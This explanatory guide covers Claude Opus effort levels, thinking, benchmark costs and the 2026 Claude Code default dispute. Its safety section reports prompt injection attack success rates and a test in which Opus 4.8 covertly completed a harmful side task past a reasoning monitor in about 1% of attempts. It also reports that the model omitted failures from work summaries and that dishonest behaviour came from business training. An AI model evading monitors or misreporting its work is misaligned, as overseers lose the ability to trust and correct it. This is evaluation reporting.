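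These results support Anthropic's claim that thinking on every request is wasteful. They also suggest a possible reason for Mollick's experience. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so training can penalise the model whenever it skips reasoning it needed. A policy analysis or an essay draft has no answer to check in this way, so the penalty is much harder to calculate. A model trained mainly on checkable tasks could learn to recognise a hard equation but not a hard question about immigration law. Anthropic has not described how it trained Opus 4.7 to decide when to think, so it is unknown whether this happened.

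Developers can also train a model to follow a numerical setting for reasoning length instead of letting it choose. In *L1*, another 2025 paper, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model to solve problems while keeping to a length stated in the prompt, so users could trade length against accuracy by changing the number. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters but outperformed the much larger GPT-4o at equal reasoning lengths. Anthropic's removal of the number was a product decision, and the research does not show that it was technically necessary.

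### How far the Opus 4.8 selector answers the complaint

The effort selector was added to claude.ai and Cowork six weeks after Opus 4.7. It resolves one of Mollick's objections, that people who did not use Claude Code could not set the level. Someone who wants a careful reading of a contract can now choose max and expect the model to think more often and for longer.

A small test by the journalist Kelsey Piper suggests that this can make a difference. She gave Opus 4.7 about 1,000 words of her unpublished fiction and asked who had written them. Through the API, with thinking at its maximum, the model named her in all five attempts. In the chat application, where she could not choose the thinking level, it was right only some of the time, and sometimes only after she pressed it to think more. The model also receives different standing instructions in the two products, so effort may not explain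 the whole difference.

The selector does not let users force the model to think. The version of Anthropic's guide with examples for Opus 4.8 said that the model "always thinks" at xhigh and max. The later version, with examples for Opus 5.5, says only that the model thinks more readily and more deeply at these levels, and that no level guarantees thinking on every request. The later wording is safer to rely on for Opus 4.8 too, because it describes adaptive thinking in general and matches what users reported. Lazar's wish for full thinking on every turn therefore remains unmet, particularly in long conversations, where thinking tends to decline.

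The effort selector also affects more than thinking, unlike a thinking budget. On Opus 4.5, a developer could combine a large thinking budget with a low effort level to get long reasoning followed by a brief answer with few actions. On Opus 4.8, the nearest equivalent is a high effort level with an instruction to keep the answer short.

The selector is probably enough for most people using the apps, because they wanted better answers to hard questions and didn't need an exact token count. It helps Schmalbach less, because developers already had effort levels on Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.8 added no new way to hold reasoning constant between runs.

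### Thinking after Opus 4.8

Anthropic has since moved further towards keeping thinking on. Opus 5 thinks by default, so accidentally leaving out the `thinking` field no longer turns reasoning off. According to the Opus 5 migration guide, Anthropic prefers that developers lower the effort level rather than turn thinking off, because without thinking the model occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text, which the software then doesn't run.

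Users already couldn't turn thinking off for Opus 5 in the apps, and Opus 5.5 removed the option from the API too. Adaptive thinking mode is "always on", but the model can still skip thinking on an individual request. People who complained that they couldn't make Opus 4.7 think are therefore in much the same position with Opus 5.5, although they can no longer turn thinking off by accident. Those who used Opus 4.8 with thinking off, for example to sort incoming emails quickly, have lost a setting they could rely on. At low effort, the model usually thinks briefly or not at all, but a difficult email can still lead to a longer wait and a higher charge.

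## What more effort buys in measured results

Few published tests of Opus 4.8 compare its effort levels, and most of its headline scores were measured only at max. The comparisons that exist cover puzzles, programming and a simulated business. On the puzzles, most of the gain comes between low and medium. On the programming test, scores stop rising at xhigh. In the simulated business, Opus 4.8 ended with nearly twice as much money at high as at max.

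### Puzzles

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models, uses puzzles made of coloured grids. The model sees a few pairs of grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is the harder of the two sets below. The scores and the cost per task come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The cost per solved task is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved, so it includes the money spent on failed attempts.

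| Test | Effort level | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | low | 88.0% | $0.67 | $0.76 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | $0.99 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | high | 92.0% | $1.04 | $1.13 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | max | 92.5% | $2.33 | $2.52 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | low | 62.2% | $1.68 | $2.70 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | medium | 71.7% | $2.39 | $3.33 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | high | 72.1% | $2.74 | $3.80 |

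There are no results for xhigh, and max could not finish ARC-AGI-2 because requests to the API timed out.

On ARC-AGI-1, medium effort costs 24 cents more per task than low and solves 3.5 more puzzles per hundred, so each additional solution costs about $7. Max effort costs $1.29 more per task than high and solves 0.5 more puzzles per hundred, or about $258 per additional solution. ARC Prize gives no margin of error, and the 0.5-puzzle difference could easily be chance. On ARC-AGI-2, each additional solution costs about $7.50 going from low to medium and about $85 going from medium to high.

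For puzzles like these, medium effort looks like a better choice than the default, high. This doesn't apply directly to office work or programming, where much of the benefit of higher effort comes from extra searching and checking. Those can't help much with a puzzle, which contains everything the model needs to solve it.

The later Opus 5 shows a similar pattern at the highest effort levels. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it scores 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and max effort, while its ARC-AGI-2 score rises from 88.3% at high to 90.4% at max. Scores typically level off as thinking time increases, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the effort level. At high effort, Opus 5 scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-2, at the same price per token.

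### Programming

SWE-bench Pro takes problems from software projects under active development, and the fixes tend to span several files. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model scored highest at xhigh effort and about the same at max, where it averaged 69.2% over five trials. At low effort, Opus 4.8 matched the best score of Opus 4.7, which reached 64.3% at max effort.

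Scores on this test therefore vary by about five percentage points across the effort levels from low to max. At low effort, the model solves about 93 problems for every 100 it solves at the highest levels. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi concluded from the same results that more effort can make up for about one model cycle, and not much more. The cycle from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 lasted six weeks.

At launch, Anthropic told users that the model would spend more tokens at xhigh or max "to get better results". The SWE-bench Pro results support this for xhigh but not for the step from xhigh to max.

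A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* found that the model beat earlier Opus models at every effort level on CursorBench, a benchmark from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. The quotation includes no scores or costs.

### A simulated business

Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine business to run for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices. Its score is the final bank balance. Anthropic published results at two effort levels:

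| Model | High | Max |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |

On Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated business, more effort helped Opus 4.7 but hurt Opus 4.8. Andon Labs, which runs the test, was surprised by how badly Opus 4.8 did at max effort and reran it at other levels. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that the cause is memory. A model can keep only a limited amount of text in view, and when a long job exceeds that limit, software replaces the older text with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens at max as at high, which led to more than twice as many compactions, so it may have forgotten more of what had happened in its business.

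This would also explain why Opus 4.7 did not do worse at max, where it used only about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.8 did at high. Andon Labs presents the explanation as a hypothesis and reports no experiment that varied the memory limit at a fixed effort level. The transcripts do show Opus 4.8 doing a lot of work with little benefit, rewriting the same strategy document about 100 times per run and collecting a dozen overlapping notes.

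Forgetting can't be the whole reason for the poor results, because Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 at high effort. Anthropic had removed some business training from Opus 4.8 after finding that it contributed to dishonest behaviour. Without that training, the model was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The effect of effort also varies between models. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, another post about this test, Fable 5's results stayed in roughly the same range at every effort level.

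### Scores published at a single level

Most of Anthropic's published scores for Opus 4.8 show what it can do at max. Users of the apps start at high, and API users start at high with thinking off, so neither group should expect to match those scores with the default settings. These examples show how the settings differ between tests:

| Test | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, professional tasks from 44 occupations | 1,890 rating points | max |
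| OSWorld-Verified, operating a computer | 83.4% | max |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 74.6% | high |
| USAMO 2026, mathematical proofs | 96.7% | high |
| BioPipelineBench Verified, analysis of biological data | 87.7% | thinking off |

Anthropic also plotted scores by effort level for OSWorld-Verified, two tests of online research, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The scores it gives in the text for these tests are those at max effort. Each point on the Humanity's Last Exam chart comes from one run, so small differences between neighbouring levels could be noise. In a note on another test, Anthropic warned that the public model's effort settings may have changed slightly since that test, and that some scores may not be exactly reproducible.

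Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, also measured Opus 4.8 only at max, to find its peak performance. The model scored 61.4 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, 4.1 points more than Opus 4.7. On GDPval-AA, it took 15% fewer turns per task and wrote 35% fewer output tokens than Opus 4.7. Running the index cost $4,686, compared with $5,117 for Opus 4.7, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. These figures show that the newer model was more efficient at max, but not how much of its score it would keep at a lower effort level.

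Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a revised version of the index in June, on which Opus 4.8 scored 56 at max effort. This score can't be compared with the 61.4 from May because the revised index uses a different set of measurements.

In its AA-Briefcase test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5 averaged 25.7 minutes and 76 turns per task at high effort, 34.3 minutes and 91 turns at xhigh, and 36.2 minutes and 103 turns at max. The average task took 41% longer at max than at high. Opus 4.8 took 24.1 minutes and 55 turns at max, so a newer model can take as long at high as an older one does at max.

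### Two sweeps on the Fable models

The most detailed cost figures are for Anthropic's more expensive Fable models, not Opus 4.8. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) reports two effort sweeps, in which the same model does the same tasks at several effort levels. One sweep used FrontierCode Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks in a programming benchmark, and the other used Humanity's Last Exam without tools.

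| Test and model | Effort level | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode Diamond, Fable 5 | low | 11.5% | $5.35 | about $47 |
| FrontierCode Diamond, Fable 5 | max | 30.9% | $19.00 | about $61 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 | low | about 53% | about $0.30 | about $0.57 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 | max | about 61% | about $2.23 | about $3.66 |

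On FrontierCode Diamond, max effort costs 3.5 times as much as low effort and solves 2.7 times as many tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, it costs more than seven times as much and gives 1.15 times as many correct answers. Fable 5.1 can answer about half of the exam's questions after little thought and fails well over a third even at max effort, so extra reasoning can affect only the few that remain. The programming tasks leave much more room for improvement, because Fable 5 fails nearly nine out of ten at low effort.

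On Humanity's Last Exam, the last step up in effort, to max, added about half a percentage point and raised the cost by 46%, or roughly 70 cents per question. Martin notes that the difference is smaller than the normal variation between runs, so there is no measurable gain. Even if the gain were real, each additional correct answer would cost about $140.

A newer model can also do as well at low effort as an older one does at high effort. On CursorBench 3.2, Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Some of the saving came from a cut in the price of reading stored prompts, from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. Martin calculates that Fable 5.1 would still have cost about 40% less at the old prices.

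### What the cost per solved task leaves out

In every sweep with cost figures, low effort has the lowest cost per solved task. This measure doesn't count the value of the tasks that only a higher level solves, so it doesn't show that low effort is always the best choice.

If each solved FrontierCode task is worth $200 to a company and a failed one is worth nothing, the average task at low effort brings in $23.00 and costs $5.35, leaving $17.65. At max, it brings in $61.80 and costs $19.00, leaving $42.80, so the company does better at max even though each solution costs more. Max adds $13.65 to the cost of a task and 19.4 percentage points to the chance of success, so each additional solution costs about $70. Max is better than low if a solution is worth more than that. Low is better if a solution is worth between $47 and $70, and below $47 neither level is worth the money.

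Failures also have a cost. A program can often tell at once that a puzzle answer is wrong, but someone may have to read a faulty code change to find the mistake. A mistake that nobody notices can cost far more. If each failure on FrontierCode wastes $20 of a developer's time, the cost per solved task rises to about $200 at low and about $106 at max, so max is cheaper by this measure too.

A developer could also run a cheaper level several times. Three attempts at low effort cost $16.05, less than one attempt at max. If each attempt had an independent 11.5% chance of success, at least one of the three would succeed 31% of the time, about as often as a single attempt at max. In practice the model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks, so three attempts would probably succeed less often than that. The developer would also need a reliable way to tell which attempt had worked, such as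 a good set of automatic tests.

The cost per solved task also leaves out waiting time. A developer sitting at the screen may prefer a quick attempt that often fails, while a job that runs overnight can take as long as necessary.

### Savings from lower effort on Opus 5.5

The Claude Code command `/claude-api cost-optimize` looks for ways to make an application cheaper. Martin ran it on four public benchmarks, starting from Opus 5.5, and it lowered the effort level in two of them.

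| Benchmark | Saving | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, legal reasoning | about 67% | Low effort, prompt caching and batch processing |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | about 24% | Medium effort and shorter written output |
| tau2-bench retail, customer service | about 73% | Prompt caching |
| OfficeQA Pro, questions about documents | about 72% | Batch processing and shorter documents |

On LegalBench, thinking tokens fell by about 84% while accuracy changed by less than a point, which suggests that most of the thinking on these tasks was unnecessary. But lower effort may not have caused most of the 67% saving, because caching and batch processing also reduced the bill. The last two rows show that such changes can save more than 70% without changing effort.

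The 24% saving on SWE-bench Verified has the same problem. The command set effort to medium and also limited the model's output to a few concise sentences, so the saving reflects both changes. Caching was already in use, so it didn't contribute. To isolate the effect of effort, Martin would have had to rerun the benchmark with only the effort level changed.

### When extra reasoning adds nothing or does harm

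Extra reasoning can't raise a score much if the model already solves nearly everything. Opus 5 is close to that point on ARC-AGI-1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Opus 4.8 scored 93.6% and Opus 4.7 scored 94.2%, a difference that thezvi treats as noise. A flat result on such a test is weak evidence of whether effort would help with harder work. Martin therefore recommends looking for a flat curve on a test the model has not yet mastered. If the score there stays the same as effort rises, the model is probably limited by something other than a lack of thinking.

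More effort also can't make up for missing information, because it adds no knowledge. As Martin puts it, "Deliberation only helps while there's still evidence to find." With too little effort, the model may give an answer that looks finished but is based on partial information.

Extra work is more useful when the model can keep testing its ideas. In ProgramBench, a model receives a finished program without its source code and must write a new version that behaves the same way. Opus 4.8 passed 79% of the hidden tests when allowed up to a million tokens and 88% when allowed up to five million. The model can run the original program and compare it with its own version, so each further attempt can reveal another mistake. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, Anthropic raised the score from 84.3% to 88.5% by dividing the search among several agents. Neither of these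 gains came from a higher effort level.

A model can fail to use evidence even when it is available. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. Opus 4.8 completed three levels of one game, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, switching between five conflicting theories and repeating the same clicks. It scored 1.5% overall, and the run of 55 games cost ARC Prize more than $10,000.

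Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. Gema, Hägele, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to show when this happens. In one, a model had to count two pieces of fruit, but the question also contained an irrelevant probability. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to be distracted by such details. In another, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some relied less on hours of study, a good predictor, and more on weaker ones such as sleep and stress. Worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

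The researchers chose tasks they expected to cause trouble, so the results do not show how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use. They also tested models from 2025, and Opus 4.8 may handle distractions better. The study does show that a wrong answer at max effort does not necessarily mean the task needed more thought. Removing irrelevant material from the prompt or adding an example may help more.

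Higher effort can sometimes run into technical limits. Anthropic used high effort for the mathematical olympiad because higher levels sometimes exceeded the API's token limit. Some questions from Humanity's Last Exam took longer than the hour the public API allows. Terminal-Bench has fixed time limits, so a model that takes longer to respond completes fewer steps. In an application with similar limits, a higher level may produce a better answer that arrives too late or gets cut off.

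### Safety and honesty at different levels

Anthropic has published more about how thinking affects security than about how effort does. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 against an automated attacker in 40 programming scenarios. The figures below are the attacker's success rates with and without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in most of its agent products.

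| Test | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no safeguards | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| 200 attempts, no safeguards | 57.5% | 95.0% |
| One attempt, with safeguards | 2.09% | 4.11% |
| 200 attempts, with safeguards | 37.5% | 65.0% |

With thinking off, a single attack was at least about twice as likely to succeed. An agent that reads untrusted web pages is therefore safer with adaptive thinking, which the API leaves off by default. Lower effort may also make attacks easier, since it reduces thinking, but Anthropic did not report that comparison. On an older set of attacks, however, Opus 4.7 was slightly more secure without thinking.

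Anthropic varied the effort level in a test of whether Opus 4.8 could secretly complete a harmful task alongside its assigned work. A second model read its reasoning and looked for suspicious behaviour. Opus 4.8 succeeded without detection in just over 1% of attempts, and the rate was about the same at every effort level.

Higher effort also made the model's reasoning easier to check. Anthropic gave it mathematics and physics problems with known solution methods. At higher effort levels, the reasoning behind its correct answers was more likely to include the method it must have used. This mainly helps Anthropic's monitoring, because users see only a summary of the reasoning.

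Anthropic does not break down its honesty results by effort level. In one test, Opus 4.8 summarised programming work that had partly failed and left out important problems in 3.7% of cases. In another, it traced a value through several misleading files without making any mistakes. Low effort could plausibly weaken the second result most, because the model opens fewer files and makes fewer checks at that level.

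## Choosing an effort level and testing the choice

Most people using Opus 4.8 should start at its default effort level, high, and change it only if the results give them a reason to. Developers who build coding tools or agents (programs in which the model uses tools over many steps) should start at xhigh and then test whether a lower level works as well.

### Two starting points for Opus 4.8

At launch, Anthropic's announcement presented high effort as the best balance for users in general, while its guide for API developers recommended starting at xhigh for coding and agents and at high for most other demanding work. Anthropic told developers to drop to medium or low only after measuring that quality holds. Its *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* gives the same starting points and predicts that effort will matter more for this model than for any earlier Opus.

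The advice differs mainly because it is meant for different readers. A default has to suit someone asking for a recipe, a programmer waiting at the screen and a subscriber close to a usage limit. A developer is usually working on one application, knows its tasks and can measure the results. If an agent runs unattended, a longer wait matters less, but an early mistake can spoil the work that follows.

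Claude Code users fall between the two groups. They mostly write code, for which the developer guide recommends xhigh, but Claude Code starts Opus 4.8 at high. In its release notes, Anthropic (2026) told them to use `/effort xhigh` for harder tasks, which leaves high for the rest. Hallie also recommends the default for most tasks, because at that level the model puts in about as much effort as most people would want. Hallie suggests that people who choose another level base it on the kind of work they generally do and not adjust it for every task.

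Anthropic wrote the xhigh advice for Opus 4.7 and then extended it to Opus 4.8. Following it probably costs more on Opus 4.8, because the same level seems to use more tokens.

### Which Opus 4.7 default Anthropic meant

The evidence for that is Anthropic's claim at launch that Opus 4.8 at high effort uses about as many tokens on coding tasks as Opus 4.7 did at its default. Opus 4.7 had two defaults, high on the API and xhigh in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) introduced xhigh as the Claude Code default on the day Opus 4.7 came out, and Anthropic automatically moved existing users to it unless they had chosen a level themselves.

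Anthropic very probably meant xhigh. The claim concerns coding, and the sentences after it deal with level names and rate limits in Claude Code. This reading also explains why Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from xhigh to high, since the change would have kept typical token use about the same. But this is an inference, so it isn't a reliable basis for a budget.

If the reading is right, a Claude Code user who moved from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and accepted the new default would have noticed little change in usage, while one who stayed at xhigh would have used more tokens. An API developer who kept the level at high and changed only the model name would also have used more tokens on coding tasks.

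### The default that Anthropic changed and changed back

When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default effort level to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, medium effort did slightly worse in internal tests but was much faster on most tasks, avoided the very long waits, and made usage limits last longer.

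On 4 March, Anthropic made medium the default effort level for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and explained the change in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed at medium. One person told bcherny on Hacker News that they had not known about the change until output quality collapsed. They estimated that they had spent a day on repairs because of it, and they had used max ever since.

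Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions over Claude Code's problems. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported that some users suspected Anthropic of saving computing capacity for its next model, which Anthropic denied. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and later called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff". Users had told the company that they would rather start with more intelligence and lower the effort themselves for simple tasks.

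The internal tests may have been accurate, because a slightly lower average can hide a large loss on a few hard tasks, where people most need help. Some users did not know which effort level they had, so the number who stayed at medium does not show that they preferred it.

Companies can face the same decision on a smaller scale, because Claude Code administrators can set a default effort level for their organisation's default model and cap the level users may choose. Before lowering either setting, they should check results on hard tasks separately and tell the people affected.

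In September, Anthropic again made medium the default, this time with a stronger model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic reports in its Claude Code documentation that Opus 5.5 at medium matched or beat Opus 5 at its default, high, on coding and office work in its own tests. When the default changed to medium in March, users kept the same model and got less work out of it.

### Two other faults in the same weeks

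Anthropic found three causes for that spring's complaints, and only one was the default effort level. The other two were unrelated to effort, so raising it would not have fixed them.

On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it would clear old thinking once when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared the thinking again on every later turn, so the model kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster, because the missing thinking blocks stopped the prompt cache from working. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

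Willison (2026) singled out this fault in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. He had 11 such sessions open when he wrote, and estimated that he spent more of his prompting in them than in new ones. Someone who works like this would have seen much worse results than someone who starts a new session for each task, even with the same model and effort level.

The remaining fault was an instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had seen no harm in several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

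None of the three changes affected the API. Anthropic had fixed or reversed them all more than a month before it released Opus 4.8, so they aren't evidence about that model's quality. They show that a sudden decline can come from the software around a model, and that changing the effort level may only hide the cause.

### The reported 67% fall in thinking

During the same dispute, users repeated a claim that the model's thinking had fallen by 67%. The figure comes from *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an analysis that benvanik (2026) posted on GitHub. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits Stella Laurenzo with an audit that has the same counts of sessions, thinking blocks and tool calls, so the two are almost certainly versions of one analysis. According to a note on the GitHub page, Claude wrote the text from one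 user's logs.

The analysis did not count thinking tokens. Each thinking block in the logs has a signature, a string of characters that tends to be longer when the thinking is longer. In 7,146 blocks that still had visible text, the correlation between signature length and text length was 0.971. Signature length could therefore be used to estimate the length of the thinking in blocks with hidden text.

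| Period in 2026 | Estimated median length of a thinking block | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 characters | (baseline) |
| Late February | 720 characters | −67% |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 characters | −75% |
| From 12 March | 600 characters | −73% |

The 67% fall happened before 4 March, so the switch to medium effort cannot have caused it. Cherny pointed to adaptive thinking, which became the default on 9 February, just after the baseline period. He also suggested that hidden thinking had distorted the analysis, but the thinking text was still visible in all the logs in late February.

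A shorter median thinking block does not necessarily mean less thinking in total. Adaptive thinking lets Opus 4.6 reason between tool calls, and many short blocks between calls would lower the median even if the model thought just as much over the whole task. The baseline also began before Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, so the figures may partly compare two different models.

Counts of the model's actions are more direct evidence. It read 6.6 files for every edit until 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. By then, a third of its edits were to files it had not recently read. These numbers fit the complaint that the model had become careless. However, the user had also gone from running one to three sessions at once to running five, ten or more across ten projects, so the work itself had changed. The logs are good evidence that this user got worse results, but they cannot show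 how much Anthropic's changes reduced thinking for everyone.

### Choosing a level in claude.ai and Cowork

App users can choose a level by asking how much a mistake would matter and how long they are willing to wait. The levels below follow Anthropic's help page.

| Task | Level to try first on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Simple questions, short emails, light editing | low or medium |
| Analysis of a document, planning, most everyday work | high |
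| A long job in Cowork with many files or steps | extra |
| A very difficult problem where the answer must be correct | extra, then max if the answer still falls short |

For analysis, mathematics and planning, users whose model has a thinking switch should also check that it is on. Users close to a usage limit should try lowering the effort before moving to an older or smaller model, because their current model keeps its knowledge and judgement when the effort is lower.

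To test effort levels on regular tasks, Anthropic suggests running a task at the default level and noting how long it took, how complete the answer was and how much revision it needed. The user then runs the same task one level lower, and repeats the comparison with two other types of task. Each run should be in a new chat, since the model would otherwise see its earlier answer. If a weekly report needs no more revision at the lower level, for example, the user can keep that level for the report and leave everything else at the default.

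### Choosing a level as a developer

Developers should set the effort level explicitly in every request, even when they want the default. The request then shows which level they chose, and the level stays the same if they move to a new model with a different default. They should also turn on adaptive thinking for any task that needs reasoning.

| Work | Starting level on Opus 4.8 | When to change it |
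|---|---|---|
| Sorting messages, extracting fields, short lookups | low | Go up if the model skips parts of the task |
| Routine workflows where cost matters | medium, after comparing it with high | Go up if the cheaper results need more correction |
| Analysis, difficult questions, demanding writing | high | Go down only if a test shows equal quality |
| Coding agents, long searches, jobs with many tool calls | xhigh | Go down to high if a test shows no difference |
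| Problems at the limit of the model's ability | xhigh | Go up to max only if a test shows a gain |

Programmers using Claude Code can also consider how closely they will review the work. Low effort suits brainstorming, a first sketch or renaming a function, because they will look at each result anyway. High suits fixing a bug in an existing program, where an overlooked special case could break something else. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic recommended xhigh for designing interfaces between programs, moving old code to a new system and reviewing large projects, and suggested high for people running several sessions at once.

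How a developer gives instructions also affects how many tokens Opus 4.8 uses. The model reasons more after each user message, so a task explained in ten short messages tends to use more tokens than the same task described fully at the start. A developer who finds xhigh too expensive could first try putting the goal, the limits and the relevant files in the opening message.

The level in use may not be the one the user last chose. The environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EFFORT_LEVEL` overrides any choice made during the session. If it isn't set, Claude Code uses the level chosen in the session, falling back to the level given at startup, then saved settings and finally the model's default. If an organisation has set a cap, a request for a higher level runs at the cap. Max normally lasts only for the current session, so the next session may start at a lower level.

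### More effort or a stronger model

When the model gets something wrong, Hallie recommends checking the context before changing any setting, because the prompt may be vague or the model may lack a file or tool it needs. If the context is sufficient, the next question is "did it not try hard enough, or did it not know enough?"

Skipped files, tests that were never run and large changes abandoned halfway through suggest that the effort level was too low. Raising it is likely to help, especially if the user had chosen a level below the default. If the model had all the relevant information, clearly worked through the problem and still got it wrong, a stronger model is the better choice. The same applies if it remains confidently wrong however much context the user adds.

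In the earlier invoice example, suppose the model fixes the rounding error but never opens the refund code. It could have found the second problem by reading one more file, so the user should raise the effort. If it reads all the code and the accounting notes but still misunderstands how the tax rule applies to refunds, more checking may only reinforce its mistake.

A gap in knowledge can look like a lack of effort. For example, a model may skip a file because it doesn't recognise that the file matters. Rerunning the failed task one effort level higher is an easy way to find out which problem it is. If the model reads the file and still misses the problem, the user should try a stronger model.

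On difficult work, a stronger model may cost no more per task despite a higher token price, because it may reach the answer in fewer steps and with fewer corrections from the user. Anthropic says that a leading model at low or medium effort often beats an older one at high or max, as in the Fable 5 and 5.1 results described earlier. On routine work, a smaller model usually does just as well for less money. Hallie illustrates both cases with cost curves, but these are sketches, not measurements.

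As of late 2026, Opus 5.5 is both stronger and cheaper per token than Opus 4.8, so anyone who finds Opus 4.8 inadequate at high should try Opus 5.5 at medium before paying for xhigh or max on the older model. In one of Martin's customer-support tests, moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost by about 18% with no change to the prompts. Fable 5.2 is stronger still, but costs more.

### Signs of a wrong level

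| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses instructions or stops before the job is done | Too little effort | Raise the level by one |
| It answers from the first search result or skips a check | Too little effort | Raise the level, or tell it when to use the tool |
| Answers get longer but no better | Too much effort | Lower the level by one |
| It makes changes that nobody asked for | Too much effort | Lower the level, or limit the task in the prompt |
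| It finds the right answer, keeps checking and talks itself out of it | Too much effort | Lower the level by one |
| It has everything it needs, works thoroughly and is still wrong | The model's ability | Try a stronger model |
| It forgets earlier decisions or repeats itself in a long session | Lost context | Start a new session with a summary |

When the level is about right, the model finishes the task in one or a few turns, and the wait seems reasonable for the amount of work. One bad answer doesn't show that the level is wrong, because results vary between runs.

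A badly worded prompt can produce the same signs. Opus 4.8 takes instructions literally, particularly at lower effort levels. If a user asks it to format one section in a certain way, it may leave the others unchanged unless told to change them too. If a user asks it to report only serious problems in a code review, it may examine the code just as thoroughly but leave out minor bugs it finds, which can make it look careless.

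Prompts can also cause unnecessary work. Martin planted common but outdated instructions in prompts for a customer-support system. With "verify twice", Opus 5 looked up the order again for every refund. With "be maximally thorough", it made dozens of needless searches. A developer who saw only the bill might have lowered the effort level, when deleting the instruction would have solved the problem without reducing quality.

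### Running an effort sweep

The signs help with individual tasks, but a developer choosing a level for thousands of requests needs an effort sweep. Anthropic recommends one for most of its recent models but leaves the design to the developer. A sound version has six steps:

1. Collect tasks from real use, including easy, typical and hard ones. Set aside about a third of them as held-out cases, and do not look at the results on these until the end.
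2. Decide how to grade the answers and how much quality the application needs. Use automatic checks where possible. If a person has to judge the answers, hide the effort level from them.
3. Choose the starting level and the levels on either side of it, such as medium, high and xhigh. Keep the model, prompt, tools and thinking setting the same throughout, and set `max_tokens` high enough that it does not cut off answers at the top level.
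4. Run every task at least three times at each level, starting from the same files and data each time.
5. For each run, record the grade, the input, output and thinking tokens, the number of tool calls, the total time and any time a person spent on corrections.
6. Pick the cheapest level that meets the quality requirement. Then run that level and the current one on the held-out cases.

Repeated runs are necessary because the model can solve a task once and fail it the next time, but they don't replace a large set of tasks. If the model solves 80% of 60 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points in either direction. More runs improve the estimate for those 60 tasks but provide little information about types of request that the set leaves out.

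Comparing the levels task by task gives a clearer result than comparing two averages. Suppose that, out of 60 tasks, xhigh solves six that high fails, and high solves two that xhigh fails. That is a net gain of four tasks, or nearly seven percentage points, for xhigh. But if the two levels were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 29% of the time. The developer should add more tasks before paying for xhigh on every request.

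Averages can also hide the cases that matter most, so the developer should report hard tasks separately and look at the slowest runs as well as the typical ones. An average score might not have shown the small number of very long waits that began Anthropic's trouble in early 2026, or how its solution hurt people with difficult work.

The held-out cases guard against a different mistake, which is choosing settings that suit only the test tasks. This can happen when a developer adjusts the level and the prompt until those tasks succeed. The held-out cases show whether the improvement carries over, but a developer who adjusts the settings again after seeing the results needs new held-out cases.

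### Anthropic's customer-support example

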